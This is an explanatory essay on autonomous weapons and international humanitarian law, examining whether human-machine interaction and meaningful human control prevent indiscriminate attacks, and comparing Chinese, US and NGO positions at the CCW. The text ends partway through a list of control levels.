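# Human control as a safeguard against indiscriminate killing by autonomous weapons

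## Autonomous weapons and the law against indiscriminate attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets from sensor data and attacks them without further human action. Some have defended warships for decades, and others are small aircraft that circle over an area for hours until they detect an enemy radar. Critics call them "killer robots" and fear that they will kill soldiers and civilians without distinction. A common answer is that they will not, as long as people keep control of them. The strength of that answer depends on the points in an attack at which people can exercise control, and on the legal meaning of "indiscriminate attack", which differs somewhat from the ordinary one.

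States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE), which the CCW's parties created in 2016. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus in both forums, so any one of the 128 can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

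### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon is defined as autonomous by what it does, regardless of its shape or sophistication. The fullest account of how these weapons work is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war and campaigns for new rules on these weapons. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target (such as the radar signature of a type of armoured vehicle), and strikes if they match. Whoever activated the weapon therefore knows what kind of thing it will hit, but usually not which one, or exactly when or where.

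An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A land mine has a sensor, a crude target profile (enough weight on the plate) and an explosive, and the ICRC counts it as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. Machine learning widens the range of things a profile can describe, but the weapon's behaviour may be harder to predict or explain, as the Turkish outlet Anews notes.

A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew watch the video, choose the target and fire. This is true even if the aircraft flies and navigates by itself and its missile locks on to the vehicle the crew picked. Software that recommends targets, as Israeli forces have used in Gaza, also falls outside the definition, because it applies no force and a person has to act on its output.

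In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a similar description. InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives its core as one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. The word "select" is hard to apply when planners pick out a particular column of tanks and send a weapon after it, because either the planners or the weapon could be said to have selected the target. The GGE's chair addressed this before the adoption, according to an automatic transcript of the session published by the United Nations. He explained that a specific group of targets is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. "Tanks" as a class, from which the system picks the individual tank, is not such a group, so a weapon that works from a class still fits the description.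 He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

Some governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. France, for example, has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation. Almost no weapon in service would meet that definition, and a state that adopts it can oppose autonomous weapons while keeping every weapon it owns.

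### One attack, step by step

In an attack on an enemy air-defence radar, people or machines have to find the radar, identify it, decide to strike it, engage it, and then assess the effect of the strike. The first two steps involve several judgements. A committee of the US National Academies divides target acquisition into detecting, classifying, recognising and identifying an object, and then telling friend from foe. For the radar, this means establishing that there is a signal, that it comes from a radar, that the radar is a military type, and that it belongs to the enemy. An error in any of these judgements can send even an accurate weapon to the wrong place.

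A person can act at every step of an attack by a remotely piloted drone. The crew search for a target, compare what they see with the intelligence they have, look for civilians nearby, fire, sometimes steer the missile away in its last seconds, and study the damage before deciding whether to fire again.

With an autonomous weapon, the commander, who decides on the attack and sets its limits, has to decide before anyone has found the target. That decision covers a type of target, an area and a period of time. The operator then activates and launches the weapon, and may supervise it while it finds, identifies and engages a target on its own. People can still act at three moments: before launch, when they set the limits; during the flight, if a radio link works and someone is watching; and after the strike, when they assess it. Only an intervention during the flight can take account of what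 is happening around the target at the time.

Military writers describe these arrangements by where a person stands relative to a "loop" of sensing and shooting. With a human in the loop, a person must initiate each strike. With a human on the loop, the machine strikes by itself while a person watches and can abort. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is active. Only weapons of the last two kinds are autonomous in the sense defined above.

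The labels are useful but a little misleading. They describe how a force uses a weapon at a given moment, so the same drone moves from "on" to "out of" the loop when its radio link fails. They also suggest that an attack with a human out of the loop involves no person at all. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, the defence analyst Klare (2019) is more precise about drones that an armed force releases to attack anything matching a description. He says that a person is involved, because a person launched them, but no person orders the particular killing.

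### Phalanx and Harpy

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. The crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time to approve each burst, so the gun has a mode in which it detects, tracks and fires by itself. The crew switch this mode on and can stop it. Klare notes that operators are always present to take over and that the gun cannot search for enemies elsewhere. It is bolted to the ship, and its targets are objects flying towards the ship.

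The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in hitting it. It searches for enemy radar emissions and, according to Klare, can do so for several hours. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of emitter, but which radar it strikes depends on which one is transmitting when it passes.

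Klare treats Harpy as one of the few weapons that came close to full autonomy in 2019, but does not put Phalanx in that class because the gun cannot search. Both qualify under the ICRC's definition, since both select and engage targets without human intervention. This functional definition is more useful for the question of control, but it covers weapons with very different risks. Phalanx may fire soon after the decision to activate it, in a known place and with a crew watching. Harpy may strike hours later and far away, when a radar that stood alone in a field at launch may have moved next to a clinic, and its target profile contains only radio emissions, with no information about the clinic.

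The ICRC reports that armed forces have so far typically used autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. They select and engage targets in much the same way, but armies scattered them without comparable limits, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict mines and adopt a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The comparison suggests that the record of weapons like Phalanx on civilian harm owes a good deal to where navies use them and to the operators who supervise them.

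Those conditions are loosening. The ICRC points to swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting and a widening range of targets, while InfoCom relays reports that Russia and Ukraine are already testing fleets of autonomous drones. Such reports need care because, as Anews cautions, public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack, and a strike by an autonomous drone may look the same from the ground as one by a piloted drone.

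### What the law forbids

Autonomous weapons fall under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The central text here is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warship therefore qualifies by its nature, while a school qualifies only while soldiers use it for military purposes, such as a barracks.

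Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines them in three ways. An attack is indiscriminate if:

- the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective;
- the attacker uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective; or
- the attacker uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

In each case the attack is therefore of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. The entry *indiscriminate attacks* in the ICRC's online casebook adds that the specific objective may be a person, such as an enemy soldier. The ICRC's study of customary law finds the same definition in the general practice of states, in both civil wars and wars between states. On that reading, the definition also binds governments that never joined the Protocol, such as Turkey.

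Article 51(5) classes two further kinds of attack as indiscriminate. One is a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target. The other is a disproportionate attack, in which the attacker can expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule of proportionality allows some civilian harm, but it makes even a well-aimed strike on a military target unlawful, and in the Protocol's terms indiscriminate, if the expected harm is excessive.

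Accuracy alone does not make an attack lawful. Suppose that fighters have mounted guns on ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins, a practice that Klare describes from recent conflicts. A commander sends eight loitering munitions over a country road with a profile that matches a covered truck of that model. Forty such trucks use the road that afternoon, and five of them carry guns. If the munitions meet the trucks at random, they will destroy on average one armed truck and seven belonging to farmers and traders. Each munition will have hit a truck that matched its profile, perhaps to within a metre. The attack is still indiscriminate, because the commander directed it at a kind of vehicle and not at a specific military objective. The Protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally in civilian use is not serving the enemy, and nobody could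 apply that presumption to any single truck here.

If the same munitions, with the same profile, fly over a desert track that civilians abandoned weeks ago, where every covered truck belongs to the fighters, the attack may well be lawful. The weapon is the same, so the legal difference comes from what the commander knew about the place. The ICRC would still have doubts, because a truck is a military objective only through its use, which can change between launch and strike. The organisation considers it difficult, if not impossible, to limit an autonomous weapon to lawful targets unless those targets are military by nature, such as radars and warships.

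Some weapons are unlawful wherever they are used, because no commander could direct them properly in any normal circumstances. The ICRC includes autonomous weapons whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using them to blind firing. Its argument is strong for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, since earlier tests no longer describe how the weapon behaves. The argument is weaker for a system that is opaque but does not keep learning. Article 51(4) concerns whether a weapon can be directed and its effects limited, not whether its output can be explained, and enough testing might show that an image-recognition system strikes tanks and almost nothing else in conditions like those of the test. Governments have not settled the point. The final GGE report of September 2026 dropped its references to predictability and explainability, according to Human Rights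 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The last set of rules, on precautions, is in Article 57 of the Protocol. It obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must also warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it. These duties fall on people, so in the ICRC's reading, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

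Lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon's "attack" is the whole mission or each separate strike, and whether it begins at activation or only when something triggers the weapon. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack and that it begins at activation, the last moment when a person is certain to be present. If a mission of thirty strikes instead counted as one attack, a commander could weigh the civilian deaths from the worst strike against the military gain from all thirty.

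Article 57 also requires an attack to stop, even after launch, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The crew of a piloted drone can see this on their screens, but if no one is watching when a bus pulls up beside a radar that a loitering munition has just detected, the danger to civilians does not become apparent to anyone.

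## The argument that human-machine interaction prevents indiscriminate killing

People can fulfil the duty to stop an attack that has become unlawful only if they can see the attack and interrupt it. One remedy is to keep people involved with the weapon, and China proposed a version of this to the GGE in an April 2018 position paper. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the paper's central claim that human-machine interaction is "conducive to the prevention of indiscriminate killing and maiming" that is "caused by breakaway from human control". Human-machine interaction covers every point at which people shape what a weapon does, from design and testing to activation, supervision and shutdown. A weapon breaks away from human control when people can no longer direct or stop what it does.

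China's claim is modest. "Conducive to" means that interaction helps but does not guarantee the result, and the claim covers only killing that follows from a breakaway. It does not address attacks in which the weapon does exactly what its users want. In public debate, people often make the stronger argument that human control by itself keeps autonomous weapons from killing indiscriminately.

In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) described "significant convergence" at the April session, which 84 countries attended, on the need for new law to retain meaningful human control. She wrote the report for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such a law. However, the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had explicitly rejected proposals for a ban, according to Kania.

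### Whose argument it is

Some later writing credits the argument to the GGE as a whole. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, writes that the Group argued for "positive measures" against indiscriminate action and injury after a breakaway from human control. Her quotation comes from an annex to the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts (2018). The annex is the chair's summary of the debate, prepared on his own responsibility. Devitt's quotation omits the opening words of the sentence, "It was also expressed that". The chair was recording a view that the Group had not adopted.

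That view was almost certainly China's. The report lists China's position paper among the documents for the April session, and the chair's first version of the summary, the Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), is closer to China's wording. It uses "maiming", as China's paper does, while the final report uses "injury".

In the same passage, the chair recorded the view that nobody can simply program machines to comply with humanitarian law, and that states need to clarify "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" before they can develop the measures. China had already called both terms vague in its position paper, listed in an online policy archive as AGORA's *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016).

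The Group of Governmental Experts as a whole agreed on less. It concluded that people must retain responsibility for the use of force, and that this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", as far as possible or feasible, if necessary to comply with the law.

### What China would prohibit

China's 2018 paper described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

- lethality;
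- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task";
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what people expect.

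This description is hard to reconcile with the argument. If a lethal autonomous weapon is by definition one that nobody can control or stop, human-machine interaction cannot make it safer, but can only turn it into a different kind of weapon. Noel Sharkey raised a similar difficulty at the April session, in a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018). He said that a weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous, though he called his own remark pedantic. His remark holds under China's definition but not under the ICRC's functional definition, which covers Phalanx even though the crew can stop it.

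Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) turned the list into a proposal. States would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons, defined as those with "all of the five characteristics", and regulate acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would choose its own measures for meeting these requirements. A position paper on military AI from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, however, calls only for efforts to ensure that suspension is possible.

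Requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics has odd results. An ordinary anti-personnel mine is lethal, works without human intervention, cannot be called off and explodes under anyone who steps on it, but it would not be prohibited because it does not learn.

Other weapons fall between the two categories. In 2018 delegations heard about an anti-tank artillery system that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The gunners choose the target area. The warhead then releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. The munitions either strike a target they detect or destroy themselves. In China's terms the system is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend the attack after the release, but it is not unacceptable either, because it does not strike regardless of target and does not learn.

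Kania pointed out in 2018 that even limited human involvement, or a failsafe for malfunctions, would take a weapon outside the definition. She warned that a ban on the remaining weapons could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize all the others. She also noted that China's delegation had limited its call for a ban to the use of these weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. In an extract from their work in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the researchers Qiao-Franco and Bode similarly write that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation.

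Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed did not accept that the definition was narrow. They expected rapid advances to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. China had argued for acting early at a previous session, warning states not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which China names as its model, also banned a weapon before armies relied on it.

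The reply is reasonable about autonomy but does not address the other characteristics. An armed force may well want a weapon that needs no oversight, but it has much less reason to want one that also kills regardless of target and cannot be shut down. Article 51(4) also already forbids attacks with such a weapon, so the proposed ban would add little to existing law. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), finds that China kept the cumulative test through the GGE's 2025 sessions, and that the test leaves considerable room for weapons that people merely supervise.

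### The argument step by step

The weakness of China's definition does not settle whether its argument is sound, since one can make the same argument about autonomous weapons in the ordinary, broader sense. It then needs four premises:

1. An autonomous weapon that breaks away from human control is likely to kill indiscriminately.
2. Programming alone cannot prevent this, because nobody can program a machine to comply with the law in every situation.
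3. Human-machine interaction keeps weapons from breaking away, or allows people to stop them if they do.
4. People who have control will use it to direct attacks at military objectives and to stop attacks that would be unlawful.

If all four are true, human-machine interaction reduces indiscriminate killing.

The first premise is true of only some weapons. No one can control the anti-tank munitions once they are released, but they are built to hit armoured vehicles within a small area. The official who presented them argued that their precision gave them a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. Delegations also discussed an underwater vessel, then under development, that compares sonar readings with a register of ships and holds back or diverts its torpedoes if it detects a civilian ship. If such a vessel lost contact with its operators, it would not necessarily start attacking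 civilian ships. What a weapon does after a breakaway depends on its target profile, how reliably it applies that profile, and who is nearby.

Some experts who addressed the GGE in 2018 supported the second premise. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur said that an algorithm could inform a legal or ethical decision but could not replace the judge who makes a ruling. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, said that otherwise accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors, often with high confidence. High-confidence errors are a particular problem if a weapon's designers rely on its confidence score to decide when it should hold fire.

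The American delegation thought that a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. Its paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives the example of a system confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole area is a military objective, so the commander can settle the legal question before launch, as with artillery. A commander can also send a weapon against radio emissions that civilian objects do not generally produce. This approach works well for headquarters and radars, but not for armed trucks in civilian traffic, because no boundary or signal separates them from the other vehicles.

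It also shows how broad the third premise is. Human-machine interaction includes setting a boundary before launch, designing the software and training the crew. The Group of Governmental Experts listed six "touch points", from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment after use. On this reading, every weapon involves human-machine interaction, including mines, which people design, test and lay. The premise is informative only if it specifies the kind of interaction and the failure that interaction should prevent. China asks for "necessary" interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle but specifies neither.

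### Three kinds of breakaway

People can lose control of a weapon because the machine goes beyond its limits, because the link to it fails, or because the person in charge is present but makes no decisions. The argument is much stronger against some of these failures than others.

In the earlier example of munitions above a desert track used only by enemy trucks, the commander has confined the munitions to ten kilometres of track for two hours. An operator follows them on a screen and can call off each one by radio.

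Suppose first that a navigation fault carries one munition beyond the boundary and over a busy road. The operator sees its position on the map and aborts. China's argument works best in this case, because the operator's check does not depend on the faulty part of the machine. China seems to have had this kind of failure in mind in its 2018 paper, which raises concerns about weapons that learn to do more than people expect and that nobody can terminate. Similarly, some delegations told the GGE that a system must not be able to give itself new purposes and that the operator must be able to intervene.

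The operator still has to notice the fault in time. A map makes it easy to see that a munition has left its area. But to notice that a munition inside its area has mistaken a water tanker for an armed truck, the operator also needs a clear image and a few seconds to study it.

Now suppose that the munition works perfectly but the enemy jams the radio. The munition is still within its limits, but nobody can change or stop what it does. If families drive back along the track in the second hour, the attack may become unlawful without the operator knowing. More supervision would not help, because it depends on the radio link. The only remaining protection would come from people's earlier decisions about the area, the period, the target profile and how the munition should behave without a link.

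The chair's 2018 summary includes the view that communication links, "even if intermittent", must be maintained so that people can take the ultimate decisions. That aim is sensible, but the enemy has every reason to disrupt the links. A US Department of Defense directive, which the American paper quotes, is more useful here. If a weapon cannot complete an attack in the time its commander intended, the directive requires it to terminate the attack or ask an operator for further input. A munition without a link can still terminate the attack. But jamming can also interfere with satellite navigation, so the munition may stray over the road just when the operator can no longer call it back.

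In the last case, the link works and the munition stays within its bounds. It sends the operator an image of each truck and waits for approval, but the operator is handling a dozen munitions and presses "approve" within a second or two each time. The United States points out that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" if they only reflexively press a button to approve strikes.

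The argument is weakest here, because human-machine interaction never stops, and more of it would mean more button presses. The operator lacks information and time, and perhaps the authority to refuse. Theories of meaningful human control are attempts to specify how much of each is enough. China's definition does not help and may make things worse, because it counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human intervenes at any point during the task. A state could therefore take a weapon outside the prohibited category by adding a button that an operator presses without looking.

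### Whether machines would discriminate better

The fourth premise is that people will use their control well. But soldiers in full control of their weapons have massacred civilians out of anger or under orders, and many more have killed the wrong people by mistake. Human interaction with a weapon does not prevent an indiscriminate attack that the commander wants to carry out.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that autonomous weapons might eventually comply with the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, at least in narrow and well-defined missions. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge. It could also combine information from more sensors than a soldier can take in. Arkin's claim is about what engineers could build, and it does not imply that present weapons are good enough.

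Several experts made related claims to the GGE in 2018. Mary Cummings of Duke University said that if engineers solved existing problems with computer perception, autonomous weapons would be far more discriminating than people, whose reactions are slow. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directs a Russian robotics institute, said that human error causes ten per cent of all losses in unmanned systems, and cited an American example of software that identified moving objects with fewer errors than people. Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argued that if autonomy could bring humanitarian benefits and comply with the law, using it would be more ethical than not using it.

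These claims are plausible, but there is little evidence for them, at least in the chair's summary. Cummings's condition is a major one because the perception problems are a main reason for doubting the weapons. Pshikhopov's ten per cent concerns losses in unmanned systems, not civilians killed in error. His other example is more relevant, but identifying an object is only one part of distinction. Software may recognise a pickup truck more reliably than a tired soldier and still be unable to determine whether it belongs to a farmer.

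Even if machines became better than people at telling military objectives from civilian objects, human control could still prevent some wrongful strikes, depending on its form. Suppose a weapon's software examines 1,000 objects and wrongly marks 20 civilian vehicles as targets. An operator who can only veto strikes, and who catches 14 of the errors, reduces the number of wrongful strikes to six, even if the operator alone would have made many more mistakes than the software. If the operator approves everything, all 20 strikes go ahead. If the operator can also order strikes on objects the software rejected, and orders ten of these wrongly, the total rises from six to 16.

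Arkin's claim is therefore a strong objection to a rule that people must choose every target, but a much weaker one to a rule that they must be able to stop an attack. A veto still takes time, which a warship's crew may not have when a missile is approaching, and the operator will sometimes stop lawful strikes. A veto also works less well when the person and the software rely on the same poor image, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

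### The American account: carrying out the commander's intent

The United States drew a different conclusion from the weaknesses of human control. Its August 2018 paper argues that the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Control over a weapon can be a useful means to this, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The paper says that taking control away from a person can even serve that person's intentions, and gives the example of a system the US Air Force fits to aircraft, which takes over when it detects an imminent collision with the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

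On this account, human-machine interaction should prevent "unintended engagements". The term covers force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target, as well as civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An attack on the right target can also be unintended if the facts change after the commander has authorized it. The United States gives the example of a ceasefire negotiated between the authorization and the strike.

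The United States relies on its own procedures to prevent such failures. It tests weapons under realistic conditions, including the enemy's likely countermeasures. Senior officials review weapons that use autonomy in new ways before formal development and again before fielding. Operators need training, partly because studies found that operator error was often to blame when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

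Unlike a simple demand for a human in the loop, this account explains what is wrong with an operator who approves everything. It also explains why a weapon might be acceptable even if nobody can steer it in flight, and it directs attention to testing and training, where people can prevent errors that an operator would have no time to correct.

But an attack that goes as the commander intended is lawful only if the commander's intentions were lawful. If the commander means to destroy every covered truck on a busy country road, munitions that do so have worked as intended, but the attack is still indiscriminate. The United States replies that commanders must make the legal judgements themselves and remain responsible for their use of the weapon. That is correct as a statement of the law, but holding a commander responsible afterwards does not prevent the attack.

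Another difficulty arises when a weapon searches for hours. The commander intended to strike a type of target, not the particular truck that turned onto the road in the second hour. The longer the weapon flies and the more varied the traffic, the less anyone can infer about a given strike from the commander's intention.

The United States also opposes international standards for human-machine interaction, arguing that technical progress could soon make them obsolete. It prefers that states exchange practices and review their own weapons, and it says the "appropriate" level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This argument has some merit, since a rule written for radar-hunting munitions may not suit swarms well. The US approach also leaves each state to decide whether its own weapons are good enough, much as China's would for acceptable weapons.

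The two governments differ more clearly over the power to stop an attack. In its paper, the United States approves of artillery shells that sense categories of targets and guide themselves to those targets, because the shells serve the intentions of the forces that fire them. Such a shell fails China's condition for an acceptable weapon if nobody can suspend it after firing, however accurately it strikes.

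## What meaningful human control means

China asks for "necessary" human-machine interaction and the United States for "appropriate" human judgement, but neither government specifies how much is enough. Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to press governments to say. Under this standard, people must have enough information, time and power over a weapon's use of force to decide its effects and be accountable for them. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have since proposed several tests for whether a weapon meets the standard, and these tests give opposite results in some important cases.

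### From a phrase to a list of conditions

The phrase owes its place in the debate to Article 36, a British organisation that takes its name from the rule in Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. An article on robotic warfare had used it about a decade earlier, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a response to British policy. A minister had promised parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 note from the Ministry of Defence said that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of humanitarian law. The promise and the note are compatible because, as Article 36 observed, a person always sets some parameters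 of a weapon's mission. The organisation therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know the surroundings of the target, the reason the system has proposed a particular object, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- Action: an operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
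- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its results.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. It also discusses sensor-guided anti-tank munitions, which respond to "proxy indicators" of a target, such as engine heat, that a tractor or a school bus may also give off. Commanders compensate by using these weapons only over a small area and for a short time, so that they can know what else is there.

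In 2015 the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three conditions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and armed forces must have trained its operators, well enough for the control to be effective. These conditions do not require anyone to steer or recall the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre were wary of a standard strict enough to outlaw weapons whose lawfulness nobody had disputed.

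Article 36 (2016) revised its own list in a paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes, who drew on joint work with the political scientist Heather Roff. The same four elements appear in the briefing paper that Roff and Moyes published together that month:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
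- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and
- accountability to a certain standard.

Predictability in this sense depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. In equally complex environments, a weapon's effects are less predictable if it operates over a larger area or for longer, so people have less control over it. But a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. Information also goes out of date, so Article 36 thinks a weapon that operates for a long time may need some means of intervention. This is its main difference from Horowitz and Scharre, who leave more to the decision before launch.

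### The responsibility gap

One reason to demand meaningful human control is to prevent harm, and another is to ensure that someone is responsible if harm occurs. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

People usually hold the maker or user of a machine responsible for what it does because one of them could foresee and control its behaviour. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if a machine goes on learning while in use, neither may be able to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame either of them. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers can say they warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander can say nobody could have foreseen its choice of target, and punishing the machine would be pointless.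 Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Criminal law has a similar difficulty because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini explain, a conviction for an international crime requires a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If a weapon unexpectedly attacks a market, prosecutors may be unable to prove any of these against the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers or the officials who reviewed the weapon.

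The gap may be narrower than Sparrow feared. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept the blame for the result. A commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is in much the same position, and a court might call the decision reckless. It is harder to blame a commander who had good grounds to trust a weapon that then failed. Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent such cases by requiring that someone understands the weapon before anyone uses it.

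Having someone who is responsible for a killing may still not prevent it. For example, a commander who orders a massacre is fully responsible for it, so the massacre can occur without any gap in responsibility.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the most developed theory of meaningful human control, which they base on philosophical work about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible only for decisions that escape ordinary causes such as biology and upbringing. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even though their actions have causes, as long as they have the right kind of control. On this view, giving part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove human responsibility, because the machine can be part of a causal process that a person controls.

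Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their account of the right kind of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call it "guidance control". The first of its two conditions is that the process leading to an action must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street, knows he should help and cannot leave the house does not meet this condition. The second condition is that the process must be the person's own. People who act after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to the combination of person and machine.

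Their tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make this precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that an attacker relies on some method, such as a sensor and its software, to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the presence of children if it meets two conditions:

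1. If children were present, the method would indicate that they were.
2. If no children were present, the method would not indicate that they were.

Both conditions are about what would happen in different circumstances, so a record of correct results is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its results were good, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon might similarly learn to recognise the places where armies usually park their trucks instead of the trucks themselves. The authors do not demand perfect reliability, and accept that users may have to set a reasonable threshold.

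A weapon must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If a commander would call off a strike on learning that children were present, the weapon and its operators must together be able to hold fire when children are present. The relevant reasons may also be those of designers or legislators, so a weapon that does not fire outside legal limits could still be under human control. The theory does not settle whose reasons should prevail, and the authors acknowledge that people who accept it may disagree about whether a given weapon satisfies it.

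The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when the weapon strikes. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for the earlier decision to drink and drive.

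A weapon can fail this condition even if everyone involved means well. Suppose its programmers know it cannot recognise ambulances but assume commanders will keep it away from them. The commanders accept responsibility for where they send it but believe it can recognise ambulances. Nobody both knows about the limitation and accepts responsibility for where the weapon is sent.

Meeting the condition would demand a lot of commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for closer supervision, the means of deactivating it, its vulnerability to enemy tampering and the training of its operators. The two authors doubt that one can assume commanders will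 assess all this properly just because a procedure tells them to.

### Levels of control and if-then rules

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into orders that an armed force can follow. The roboticist Noel Sharkey instead ranked weapons by how people and software divide the work of choosing and attacking targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini use his five levels in a slightly modified form:

1. A person selects the target and initiates the attack.
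2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
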